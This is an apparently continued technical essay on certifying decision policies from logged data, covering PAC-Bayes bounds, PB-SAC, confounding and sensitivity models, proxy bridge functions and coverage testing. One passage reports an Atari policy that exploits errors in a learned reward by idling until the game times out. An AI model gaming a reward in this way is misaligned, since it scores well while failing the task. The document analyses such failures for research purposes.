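The size of the noise may explain both results. By the paper's formula, with 12,000 records and at most ten candidates kept, the noise added to each bound averages at least 29 in absolute size. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds can differ by only about 2. The first round is therefore close to picking candidates at random. That could work well in the messaging trial, because the company had built the candidates from the rest of its 1.2 million records and many of those candidates probably met both conditions. The paper doesn't compare its first round with simply picking ten candidates at random, which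 would need no stability correction.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Bonferroni gives every candidate the same share of the error probability. A developer who expects the best policy to be close to the current one could give nearby policies larger shares, which would make their penalties smaller. A PAC-Bayes bound extends this weighting to infinitely many policies.

The developer fixes a prior μ, a probability distribution over policies that doesn't depend on the certifying data. After seeing the data, the developer chooses another distribution ρ, called the posterior. Neither distribution has to come from Bayes' rule. The lower bound applies to the average value of policies drawn from ρ, and it holds for every ρ at once, so the developer can choose the ρ that makes the bound highest.

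Suppose the data give each policy π an estimate V̂(π), which averages n independent values between 0 and 1. The proof has four steps.

1. For one fixed policy, Hoeffding's lemma limits how often the estimate is much too high. For any κ > 0, the expectation of exp( κ(V̂(π) − V(π)) − κ²/8n ) is at most 1.
2. Average this quantity over policies drawn from μ. Since μ doesn't depend on the data, the order of averaging doesn't matter, and the expectation is still at most 1.
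3. By Markov's inequality, the average over μ exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
4. For any function f and every ρ, the average of f under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖μ) + ln E_μ[e^f]. Take f to be the exponent from step 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior then satisfies

E_ρ[V] ≥ E_ρ[V̂] − (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ))/κ − κ/8n.

The developer has to fix κ in advance. A standard refinement removes κ and gives a penalty of √( (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

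Only step 3 can fail by chance, and it doesn't involve ρ. The inequality in step 4 always holds, so choosing ρ after seeing the data adds no further chance of error. The bound accounts for the choice through the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. With a uniform prior over 2,949 policies, choosing a single policy gives a divergence of ln 2,949, or about 8, much as in the Bonferroni correction. Spreading the posterior evenly over the better half gives only ln 2, or about 0.7.

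For a neural network, the prior and posterior usually give each weight a normal distribution. Shifting one weight's mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Halving one weight's standard deviation adds 0.32, so halving all of them in a network with 70,000 weights adds about 22,000. Fixing the weights exactly makes the divergence infinite. A useful bound therefore requires a posterior that stays almost as wide as the prior for most weights, and the bound covers a policy that draws its weights at random from that posterior.

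### Results for single decisions

The clinic makes one decision per episode, so its problem is a contextual bandit. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023) uses the logging policy as the prior and treats a randomised policy as a mixture of deterministic rules. The clinic's current policy, for example, is "always A" with probability 0.9 and "always B" with probability 0.1. The KL divergence from this prior is ln 10, or 2.3, for "always B", but only 0.04 for a policy that chooses B with probability q = 0.2.

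Applied to the clinic's 1,000 records, one of their bounds gives "always B" a floor of 0.40, compared with 0.313 from Bonferroni, even though the bound covers every value of q instead of five. At q = 0.2, however, the bound gives only 0.31, while Bonferroni gives 0.455, because the bound uses the largest possible weight, 10, even for policies that rarely choose B. A better inequality can matter as much as a better correction. If the betting method of Ryu and colleagues has to cover five policies, the gambler must reach 100 units instead of 20, which lowers the floor for "always B" from 0.44 to about 0.41.

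Sakhi and colleagues ran experiments on four labelled collections: clothing images (FashionMNIST), handwritten characters (EMNIST), photographs (NUS-WIDE) and video (Mediamill). A policy chose a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. The logs had 29,444 to 153,700 records and 10 to 101 possible labels. The researchers trained each logging policy on a separate 5 per cent of the training data, so the prior was independent of the log. They varied how random the logging policy was and, for each bound, trained a policy to maximise the floor at 95 per cent confidence.

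London and Sandler's earlier bound never certified an improvement over the logging policy, and on some data sets its floor was no better than the worst possible reward. The bound from the clinic example did well when the logging policy was nearly random, but sometimes failed when the logging policy strongly favoured particular labels. A third bound certified an improvement in every setting. It accounts for the actual spread of the weights and reduces their effect by measuring rewards relative to one half. Bounds with higher floors led to policies that performed better on separate test data.

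Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, compared the available bounds experimentally. For policies learned from a fixed log, some of the lower bounds on reward were surprisingly tight, and one algorithm learned neural-network policies with competitive rewards and non-vacuous guarantees. The tightest results came from data-dependent priors, which use part of the data to set the prior and the rest to certify the posterior. This resembles sample splitting, except that the policy can still learn from the certifying data, though doing so increases the KL term and loosens the bound.

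Bounds on the total loss of an algorithm that learns while it acts were all loose, and the algorithms designed around them performed noticeably worse than the best alternatives. Flynn and colleagues attribute this to crude bounds on the variance of importance-weighted estimates.

### A bound for whole episodes

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to long episodes in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for such problems used the Bellman error and required an amount of data that grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The new bound uses returns directly, and the data it requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 instead of 100 million.

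Steps within an episode depend on one another, so the theorem needs a measure of how long the dependence lasts. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the state no longer reveals much about where the system started. The theorem uses a scaled version, written τ_min. For rewards between 0 and R_max and T episodes of H steps, the average value under the posterior is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than its estimate minus

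√( R_max² (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) × τ_min × (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) ).

With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and long episodes, returns can range from 0 to 100. In this setting, if T = 1,000, the KL divergence is 50 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 1.6 points when τ_min is 1, 5.2 when it is 10 and 16 when it is 100.

The lowest of these figures is unattainable because τ_min is a number of steps multiplied by a factor of at least 4. It is therefore at least 4, and the smallest possible penalty is about 3.3. A τ_min of 100 corresponds to a system whose state stops depending on its starting point within 25 steps.

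A simpler method needs no mixing time. Since the episodes are independent, a developer can treat each return as one observation between 0 and 100 and use the standard PAC-Bayes penalty. For the same KL and number of episodes, that penalty is about 17 points. The new theorem improves on this only if τ_min is below about 107.

#### Training against the bound

Zitouni and colleagues built the theorem into PB-SAC, a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which is a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a second network that estimates its value. PB-SAC keeps a bell-shaped posterior around the current policy's weights. Every 20,000 steps, it runs the current policy for 100 episodes of up to 500 steps and estimates the mixing time. It then uses some of those episodes to adjust the posterior to raise the lower bound, and the rest to compute the bound it reports.

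Changing the policy this way leaves the value network out of date. PB-SAC therefore freezes the policy for a while and retrains the value network on 256 policies drawn from the posterior. Without this step, performance dropped after every update and then slowly recovered.

PB-SAC performed about as well as ordinary SAC on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the certified floor became informative within 100,000 steps and generally rose as the policy improved. PB-SAC also beat SAC and an earlier PAC-Bayes algorithm, PBAC, on a version of Ant with very delayed rewards.

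The experiments used 100 episodes, a tenth as many as the worked example. With a KL of 50 and the paper's error probability of 10 per cent, the penalty is then about 16 points for a τ_min of 10 and 51 for a τ_min of 100. Holding back some of the episodes for training makes the penalty larger.

#### Does the guarantee hold?

PB-SAC estimates the mixing time from how quickly rewards stop being correlated, cross-checks this against other signals, and uses the largest estimate so far. This is cautious, but the result isn't an upper bound with a known probability of error. The theorem's mixing time covers the worst pair of starting states, including states that may never appear in 100 episodes. Rewards can also look uncorrelated while something slower persists, such as a robot being stuck on one of two kinds of surface. If the estimate is too low, the floor can be false, as Zitouni and colleagues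 acknowledge. They repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with fixed values from 1 to 1,000 and report that the floors remained meaningful even at high values, but this doesn't establish the correct value.

The importance weights cause a more serious problem. PB-SAC collects episodes with one policy and reweights them to evaluate others drawn from the posterior. The proof assumes that weighted rewards are bounded and concludes that changing one step affects the result only by that step's discounted reward. This is true of ordinary returns, but an episode's weight depends on every action in it. If an episode has a return of 60 and a weight of 1, a different final action that halved the weight would lower the weighted return by 30, while the theorem's limit on the change from the last of 500 steps is less than 0.01. Clipping the weights doesn't remove this effect, so the proof doesn't establish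 the theorem for weighted episodes.

The software also uses self-normalised weights, whereas the paper's analysis assumes clipped weights. Unlike clipped weights, self-normalised weights can be larger than the true weights.

PB-SAC regularly shifts the prior towards the current posterior, which keeps the KL small. Each bound uses fresh episodes, collected after the last change to the prior, so the prior does not depend on them. Using the same episodes to set the prior and certify the posterior would make the bound invalid.

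If the posterior was fixed without using the fresh episodes, an ordinary held-out bound, which has no KL term, can replace the PAC-Bayes bound in the final certificate. A developer could draw a new policy from the posterior for each of 1,000 fresh episodes, run it and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the returns. The penalty would be 3.9 points, and the developer wouldn't need importance weights or an estimate of the mixing time. PAC-Bayes is most useful when there are too few episodes to hold any back.

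A million training steps produce 50 bounds, each with its own 10 per cent chance of being false. If someone uses these bounds to select the best checkpoint, the chance that the selected bound is false can exceed 10 per cent. Dividing the error probability by 50 corrects for this selection. The correction widens the penalty only slightly because the KL is already large. If the KL is 50, the increase is less than 4 per cent.

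### From a reported number to a certificate

For a PAC-Bayes lower bound to count as a certificate, the developer has to fix the prior, the reward limits and any clipping level before collecting the certifying data. The theorem must cover the estimator that the software actually uses. Any mixing time must be a proven upper limit, or an upper confidence bound whose own error probability is included in δ. A developer who has neither can treat each whole episode as a single observation. If the developer can choose among several bounds, δ has to cover the chance that any of them fails.

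The deployed policy must also be the one the theorem covers, which draws a set of weights from the posterior at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end. Developers more often deploy a single network that uses the posterior mean of the weights, which the bound doesn't cover. This network can perform badly even when every policy in the posterior is good. For example, if half of the policies steer left around a pillar and half steer right, the averaged network may drive into it.

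The certificate also does not cover drawing one network at random and using it permanently. If policies from the posterior fail 1 per cent of the time on average, up to a tenth of them could fail 10 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to deploy one network can freeze it and certify it on fresh episodes.

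## When records omit the state, the reason or the reward

The clinic assigned treatment B at random to one patient in ten, regardless of condition, so the 100 patients on B were a fair sample of everyone in its log. In most logs, people or programs chose actions for reasons that the records may omit. How much this undermines a certificate depends on who had the missing information.

Suppose half of the clinic's patients are frail, and B succeeds for 75 per cent of robust patients and 25 per cent of frail ones. If nobody can tell who is frail, frail and robust patients have the same chance of being drawn for B. About half of the patients on B are then frail, and the success rate across everyone on B is about 0.50, the true value of "always B". But if doctors can see frailty, use it to choose the treatment and don't record it, the patients on B are no longer a fair sample of the clinic's patients.

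In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) make the same distinction for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of problems with a hidden state. They call a problem unconfounded if the logging policy depended only on observable variables, and confounded if it depended on the hidden state.

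### A state that nobody saw

Importance sampling still works in the unconfounded case, because the environment's probabilities cancel even when the state is unobserved. The analyst has to condition the logging probabilities on every input to the logging policy, not only the latest observation.

The number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with episode length. Zhang and Jiang ask when another method can avoid this for a target policy that depends on the whole history, such as a treatment rule that accounts for how the patient responded to earlier drugs. They assume that the recorded histories together give information about every hidden state, and that later observations help reveal what the state was. A single observation is informative enough in the easier version, but the harder version may require the rest of the episode.

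Methods that consult the target policy only on recorded histories cannot succeed in general with a polynomial number of episodes, even in the easiest version of the problem. A long episode has so many possible histories that most never appear in the log, so these methods have no information about what the target policy would do in them. A model-based method can succeed because it can consult the policy on any history. It picks the candidate model under which the logged data are most likely, then computes the target policy's value in that model. Zhang and Jiang prove that a polynomial number of episodes is enough for this method if the logging policy ignores history or if single observations reveal the state. They left open the case in which the logging policy uses history and it takes several steps of observations to reveal the state, and conjectured that it was intractable.

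*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) confirmed the conjecture with a pair of small artificial problems. The first action sets a hidden bit, and the final reward equals the bit. Each later action either preserves the bit or replaces it with a random one. The target policy always preserves it, while the logging policy does so a quarter of the time. The problems differ only in how likely the bit is to start at 1, which makes the target policy's value 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other. After any replacement the problems look identical, so they can be distinguished only by episodes in which every later action preserved the bit. With H steps, the logging policy produces an average of one such episode in every 4^(H−1).

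The theorem implies that 50,000 episodes of ten steps are too few. With that many, any method would have at least a 3 in 8 chance of missing the value by more than 0.125 in at least one of the two problems. For episodes of 20 steps, 50 billion are too few. Yet the usual checks would all pass: the logging probabilities are known, every action has a probability of at least one in eight, and the conditions on histories and later observations hold equally well at every length.

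Luo and colleagues also show that the model-based method works if the recorded quantities correctly predict each candidate model's future value after every possible history. The number of episodes needed is then polynomial but can still be very large. With ten steps, 1,000 candidate models and small values for the formula's constants (2, 2 and 1), finding the value to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 127 million episodes.

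Better recording can help more than better analysis. In one example, a sensor reading taken before the bit is replaced preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost. If the sensor has an unknown bias, readings taken after replacements are also needed to calibrate it, since the distribution of the bit is known then. When both kinds of reading are recorded at a fixed rate per episode, the number of episodes needed no longer depends on their length.

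### A reason that nobody recorded

Now the doctors choose the treatment. They give B to 18 per cent of robust patients and 2 per cent of frail ones, and the charts omit frailty. Typical numbers for 10,000 records are:

| Patients | Total | Given B | Recovered on B | Success rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 5,000 | 900 | 675 | 0.75 |
| Frail | 5,000 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 |

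The analyst sees only the last row, which the random draw produced. But "always B" would treat as many frail patients as robust ones, so its value is 0.50. The current policy's value is known to be 0.52 because it is the average outcome of what the doctors did.

Importance sampling fails here because the analyst gives every patient on B a weight of 10, when the correct weights are 1/0.18, or about 5.6, for robust patients and 1/0.02, or 50, for frail ones. With 10,000 records, the empirical Bernstein floor is about 0.62, well above the baseline. The hospital would therefore certify a change that would result in 200 fewer recoveries per 10,000 patients. The floor would exceed the true recovery rate almost every time, despite the stated error probability of 5 per cent.

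More data do not help. With 1,000 records the floor is 0.395, which is true only because the bound is so loose. The floor passes 0.50 at about 2,000 records and then climbs towards 0.70.

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020) give an example from driving in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*. Suppose tired drivers drive more slowly and have more accidents. Footage from cameras above an intersection doesn't show who is tired, so a system that learns from it may conclude that driving fast is safe.

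The bias can make a policy look better or worse than it is. Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a logging policy that usually matched its action to a hidden state. From 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, a standard method that treated the visible observation as the state estimated the target policy's value at 7.0, but the true value was 4.94. When the logging policy usually did the opposite, the estimate was 3.0 and the true value was 5.03.

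Shi and colleagues state that the absence of unmeasured confounders cannot be tested from the data, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) also calls this assumption unverifiable. An analyst who can't rule out confounding has to assume a limit on its strength or find recorded variables that stand in for the missing one.

### How wrong could the odds be?

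Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding and computes the range of values that fit both the limit and the records. In the marginal sensitivity model, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) credits to Tan, the odds of treatment given everything the doctor knew may differ from the odds in the records by at most a factor of Γ in either direction.

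The recorded odds of B are 1 to 9. With Γ = 2, each patient's true odds lie between 1 to 18 and 2 to 9, so the correct weights lie between 5.5 and 19. (Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give formulas for these limits but print them the wrong way round.) The worst case for B gives every success the smallest weight and every failure the largest. With 70 successes and 30 failures per 1,000 records, the self-normalised estimate is then

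(70 × 5.5) / (70 × 5.5 + 30 × 19) = 0.40.

Swapping the weights gives 0.89. The range is therefore 0.40 to 0.89, before allowing for sampling error. It includes the baseline's 0.52, so the records no longer support the change.

The analyst can narrow the range slightly, to between 0.43 and 0.84, because the correct weights must average 10 over the patients on B, as they did with the random draw. The table shows the narrower range for other values of Γ.

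| Γ | Range for "always B" |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 to 0.79 |
| 1.67 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| 5.4 | 0.19 to 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.07 to 0.97 |

In the last row, the records show outcomes under B only for the tenth of patients who received it. If the other nine-tenths had received B, all or none of them might have recovered. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* develops bounds for sequential decisions. These bounds hold under arbitrary confounding, and the paper notes that assumption-free bounds can be conservative.

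Sampling error lowers the floor further. If no weight exceeds 19, the failure rate of "always B" is at most 19 times the share of all patients who received B and failed. That share was 300 in 10,000, and its 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 3.3 per cent. If we treat the 10 per cent treatment rate as exact, the floor for "always B" is about 0.37.

#### Who can vouch for the factor

Γ cannot be estimated from the log. Kallus and Zhou suggest checking how the conclusion changes over a reasonable range of values, but someone still has to choose that range. The doctors are the obvious people to ask, since they know what they consider but leave out of the charts. Reviewers could also examine a sample of patients and measure the frailty that the charts omit. Another common check is to leave out a recorded factor, such as age, and see how far the odds move. This gives a rough scale for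 Γ, though the hidden factor may affect the odds more than any recorded one.

In the clinic, a factor of 2 would be too small, because a frail patient's odds of getting B are 1 to 49, which differ from the recorded odds by a factor of 5.4. The range for Γ = 2 still contains the true value of 0.50, but only because it allows for a hidden variable that predicts every patient's outcome perfectly, and frailty is a weaker predictor.

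The factor also depends on the sensitivity model. Rosenbaum's model, which is closely related to Tan's, compares two patients with the same recorded data. The clinic's factor is 10.8 under Rosenbaum's model, because the comparison is directly between robust and frail patients. A certificate should therefore state the model, the factor and who vouches for it. It should also give the factor at which the conclusion changes, here 1.67, so that readers can judge whether confounding that strong is plausible.

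#### Long sequences of decisions

Uncertainty about the odds multiplies over an episode. If the weight at each of five visits could be between 5.5 and 19, the weight of an episode with B at every visit could be between about 5,000 and 2.5 million.

Kallus and Zhou avoid this by bounding the long-run average reward and reweighting states instead of episodes. They must assume that past treatment does not influence the hidden factor. This holds for a fixed trait, such as a patient's socio-economic status, and for a factor drawn anew at each step, but not for frailty that changes with treatment. They argue that without some such assumption the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative".

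The state weights must satisfy a balance equation, in which each state's weight equals the reweighted flow into it. The flow depends on the true logging probabilities, which the sensitivity model limits but does not fix. Any state weights that balance for some allowed set of probabilities could be the true ones, and the bounds are the lowest and highest policy values these weights give. Kallus and Zhou prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is the policy's value in some process that fits the records and the assumptions. Better statistical technique therefore cannot narrow the range without new data or stronger assumptions.

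The bounds are hard to compute. A linear program can check one set of state weights, but the search for the worst set is not convex, and the size of an exact reformulation grows super-exponentially with the number of states. Their practical algorithm uses gradient descent, which may stop before it reaches the worst case and so report a floor that is too high. For small problems, they suggest a commercial solver. They also prove that the bounds converge to the sharp bounds as data accumulate, but convergence alone doesn't give a floor with a stated error probability.

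### Measuring the missing factor indirectly

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden factor. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (Miao, Qi and Zhang, 2022) uses two kinds. An outcome-side proxy may affect the outcome but is linked to the choice of treatment only through the patient's recorded and hidden condition. A treatment-side proxy may affect the choice of treatment but is linked to the outcome only through that condition.

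Suppose the clinic records each patient's grip strength (the outcome-side proxy) and whether the patient arrived with a walking stick (the treatment-side proxy). Grip is strong in 80 per cent of robust patients and 30 per cent of frail ones.

A bridge function gives each grip result a score, chosen so that the average score in each group equals that group's success rate on B. Here the scores are 0.95 for a strong grip and −0.05 for a weak one. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.75 among robust patients and 0.3 × 0.95 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.25 among frail patients. Over all patients, 55 per cent of whom have a strong grip, the average is 0.50, which is the correct value of "always B".

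The analyst can't see frailty, and so can't find the scores this way. The walking stick makes up for it. The records for patients on B show the following:

| Patients on B | Recovered | Strong grip |
|---|---|---|
| Without a stick | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| With a stick | 60% | 65% |

The analyst looks for scores whose average matches the recovery rate in both rows:

0.775 × strong + 0.225 × weak = 0.725
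0.65 × strong + 0.35 × weak = 0.60

The solution is again 0.95 and −0.05. The method gives the right answer from confounded records, even though no one measured frailty or assumed a limit on its effect.

#### What the equations need

The analyst can separate the scores only because stick users have weaker grips than other patients. If the two rows had the same share of strong grips, the equations would not have a single solution. In general, the proxies must vary enough to reflect every relevant difference in the hidden factor, a condition called completeness. When every variable takes a finite number of values, Shi and colleagues express completeness as the requirement that a matrix of recorded frequencies have rank equal to the number of hidden states.

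An analyst can estimate that rank but cannot tell from the records how many hidden states to compare it with. If frailty has three levels that affect recovery differently, two grip results are generally too few to represent them. The two equations would still have a solution, but it could be wrong.

The required independence cannot be tested here either. Suppose patients with sticks also get extra physiotherapy, which raises their recovery rate by five points. The second row then shows 65 per cent, and the equations give "always B" a value of 0.59, when the true value is about 0.52. Two equations with two unknowns always fit exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the fit.

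Proxy estimates are also sensitive to noise, because the method divides by the small difference between the rows. With 10,000 records, the estimate for the clinic has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.014 for the plain success rate on B. Statisticians call this problem ill-posedness. It is worse for continuous variables, and in long episodes an error at one step carries over to the steps before it. Miao and colleagues prove that the total error can grow polynomially with the length of the episode instead of exponentially. To turn their bound into a floor, a user would have to know the measures of ill-posedness it depends on.

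In long episodes, Tennenholtz and colleagues use earlier and later observations as the proxies for the hidden state. Their theorem requires two kinds of matrices to be invertible. The first kind relates current observations to previous ones, and the analyst can estimate it. The second relates hidden states to previous observations, and the analyst can't estimate it because the hidden states are not observed. The method fails if the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, because earlier observations then carry no information about it.

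In Shi and colleagues' simulation, where the proxy conditions held, the bridge estimates were 5.01 and 5.07 for true values of 4.94 and 5.03. They also define a second bridge, which serves the same purpose as importance weights, and combine the two in a doubly robust estimate. When both bridges are unique, that estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which gives approximate confidence intervals. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2026) fits the bridges on several rotating splits of the records, which uses the data more efficiently than a single split.

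#### Choosing a policy pessimistically

Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, use bridge functions to choose a policy from confounded records. For each candidate policy, their algorithm P3O keeps every sequence of bridge functions that fits the records well enough and finds the lowest policy value these sequences give. It then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. The theory covers policies that use only the current observation, a fixed number of past steps or the whole history.

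They prove that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. The records need to cover only what the best policy would do, as in pessimistic methods for fully observed problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that improves history-dependent policies by gradient steps estimated from confounded records.

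The lowest value P3O finds is a valid floor if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set it keeps contains a true sequence of bridge functions. That requires valid proxies, a wide enough class of functions and a cut-off for "fits well enough" taken from the theory. An analyst who adjusted the cut-off until the results looked sensible would lose the guarantee. Pessimism allows for sampling error but not for invalid proxies. In the physiotherapy example, the set would narrow around 0.59 as the log grew.

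A hospital that doubts its proxies could randomise treatment for a small share of patients. Even a few hundred random assignments would allow a direct estimate without bridge functions, because the logging probabilities would be known.

### A reward that nobody wrote down

For many tasks, the logs don't contain the reward. For example, people can demonstrate good driving or say which of two drives they prefer, but they can't easily write a formula for the reward. Certifying a policy then involves uncertainty about the goal as well as the outcome.

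Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, define high-confidence evaluation for this case. Let R* be the demonstrator's true reward function, D the demonstrations, and g some measure of performance, such as the policy's expected return. The task is to compute a lower bound ĝ such that

P( g(π, R*) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This has the same form as an ordinary certificate, except that the data contain no rewards.

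Demonstrations alone are weak evidence for such a bound. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that they carry no information about how policies other than the expert's perform under the true reward. Demonstrations rule out rewards under which the expert would do badly, but the remaining rewards can rate other policies very differently. Rankings help because they compare good behaviour with worse behaviour.

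Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, has five steps.

1. Collect some recorded episodes and rank them, or at least compare some pairs.
2. Train a neural network to summarise each state as a short list of numbers, called features, and then freeze it. The training uses the rankings and side tasks such as predicting which action led from one screen to the next.
3. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. An episode's return is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals.
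4. Draw many sets of weights from their posterior distribution given the rankings. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the likelihood. It assumes that people prefer episode j to episode i with probability e^(βRⱼ) / (e^(βRᵢ) + e^(βRⱼ)), where R is the episode's return and β measures how reliable the preferences are.
5. Run the policy under evaluation to estimate its average feature totals, and compute its value under each set of weights. The 95 per cent floor is the value 5 per cent of the way up the sorted list.

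Because the features are frozen, drawing 100,000 sets of weights with 66 comparisons took only about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods would have had to train a new policy for each draw, which took more than ten hours.

#### Results on Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, using 12 mediocre demonstrations per game and hiding the score. In every game, policies trained on the average inferred reward outscored the best demonstration. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the trained policy averaged 391.

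They then computed floors for policies of known quality, including one that never acts. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, this idle policy exploits errors in the learned reward by keeping the game running until it times out. It had the highest average value under the inferred rewards, 102.5, although its true score was zero. Its floor was −1,557, far below the floors of four ordinary policies, which ranged from 7.9 to 31.5 and ranked those policies correctly.

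In Breakout, the floors were less reliable. The table shows the floors before and after Brown and colleagues added two ranked episodes, one from the idle policy and one from a strong policy trained on the most probable reward.

| Policy | Average value before | Floor before | Floor after | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest ordinary policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Best ordinary policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
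| Strong trained policy | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| Idle policy | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 | 0.0 |

Before the extra rankings, the idle policy had a higher floor than the weakest ordinary policy, and the strongest policy had the lowest floor. Brown and colleagues suggest that the strongest policy scored badly because no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings didn't show whether hitting them was desirable. The same problem arises when a reward model scores answers far from those it was trained on. Two rankings of well-chosen episodes corrected the results for both the idle and the strongest policy, so a developer should have people judge episodes from the policy that needs the certificate.

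#### What the 95 per cent depends on

The floors are in units of the learned reward, whose scale is arbitrary, so a developer cannot compare them with a required game score. For the same reason, the experiments show how well the floors rank policies but not whether 95 per cent of the floors are true. A developer could instead bound the difference between the new policy and the current one, since each set of weights puts both on the same scale.

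The result is a Bayesian credible bound, so its confidence level depends on the underlying model. The posterior covers only the weights on the frozen features. If the features leave out something people care about, such as how close a car passes to cyclists, no set of weights can represent the true reward, and the floor may be wrong even at a high confidence level. The preference model also treats the 66 pairs from twelve ranked episodes as independent judgements, which can make the posterior too narrow when they all come from one person's ranking. In the main Atari tests, the comparisons came from the true scores, so those tests do not show how human mistakes affect the floors.

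Step 5 adds another source of error because it estimates the policy's average feature totals from a limited number of runs. The sorted list reflects uncertainty about the reward but not about those averages. A complete certificate must allow for both, for example by assigning half of the error probability to each.

Other methods are meant to give a proven bound on the reward error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also assumes a reward that is linear in known features. It shows that the error in a policy's value is at most the error in the weights, times the largest size of the features, divided by 1 − γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and features of size at most 1, an error of 0.01 in the weights can change the value by as much as 1.

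In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) next request the demonstrations expected to reveal most about how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. They guarantee that the learned policy is probably close to the best, and describe this guarantee as the first for this kind of active learning from experts who make mistakes.

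## Checking that stated confidence matches what happens

A 95 per cent certificate can be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time if its guarantee is only approximate or one of its assumptions fails. Testers can check for this by comparing stated confidence with results, but they can compare three different things.

Coverage measures how often the bounds produced by the tester's procedure are true. A policy may also predict its own returns. Those predictions are calibrated if, for example, the return falls below the predicted 10th percentile in 10 per cent of episodes. The policy may also attach a confidence to each decision, which is calibrated if decisions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time.

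Suppose the delivery robot is 99.9 per cent confident at every junction that the corridor ahead is clear, but is right only 95 per cent of the time. This overconfident robot's predicted returns can still be accurate, because when it is wrong, it backs out and usually still arrives on time. A Clopper–Pearson certificate from independent runs also keeps its coverage, because the calculation doesn't use the robot's confidence. But if the hospital treats repeated runs on the same few routes as independent, the certificate's coverage can be far below the nominal 95 per cent, even for a perfectly calibrated robot.

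### Testing coverage

A tester can measure coverage by running the certifying procedure many times on problems where the answer is known.

1. Choose problems in which the policy's value is known from a formula or from a very large number of simulated runs. They should resemble the real case in the number of records, the overlap and the spread of returns.
2. Generate a data set and run the whole procedure on it, including any tuning and any choice among policies.
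3. Count a miss if the floor is above the true value.
4. Repeat with fresh data, and compute a confidence bound on the miss rate.

With 10 misses in 200 repetitions, the observed miss rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 8.3 per cent. With 100 misses in 2,000, the observed rate is the same and the bound falls to 5.9 per cent. If the true miss rate is exactly 5 per cent, no number of repetitions will reliably show that it is below 5 per cent, so the tester has to accept a slightly higher limit, such as 6 per cent.

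In step 2, the tester has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of build, because leaving out part of it can hide a serious fault. If a developer tests 20 builds and submits the best one, repeating the hospital's test on a single build would not reveal the fault.

A coverage test's result applies only to the problems tested. If the tester simulates the clinic without hidden frailty, an importance-sampling floor will pass the test. With frailty included and 10,000 records, almost every floor will be too high. The test can therefore show what happens when an assumption fails, but not whether the assumption holds for the real log.

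#### Bootstrap and ensemble intervals

Bootstrap floors, which come from resampling the records, can exceed the true value too often when a few records carry most of the weight. Suppose the clinic's draw picks treatment C with probability 0.005, and C works for 70 per cent of patients. About five of 1,000 patients receive C, each with a weight of 200. In about 22 per cent of such logs, every patient on C recovers. Resampling can't produce a failure that the log doesn't contain, so the self-normalised success rate is 100 per cent in every resample that includes a patient on C, and the 95 per cent floor for "always C" is also 100 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson floor for five recoveries in five is 55 per cent.

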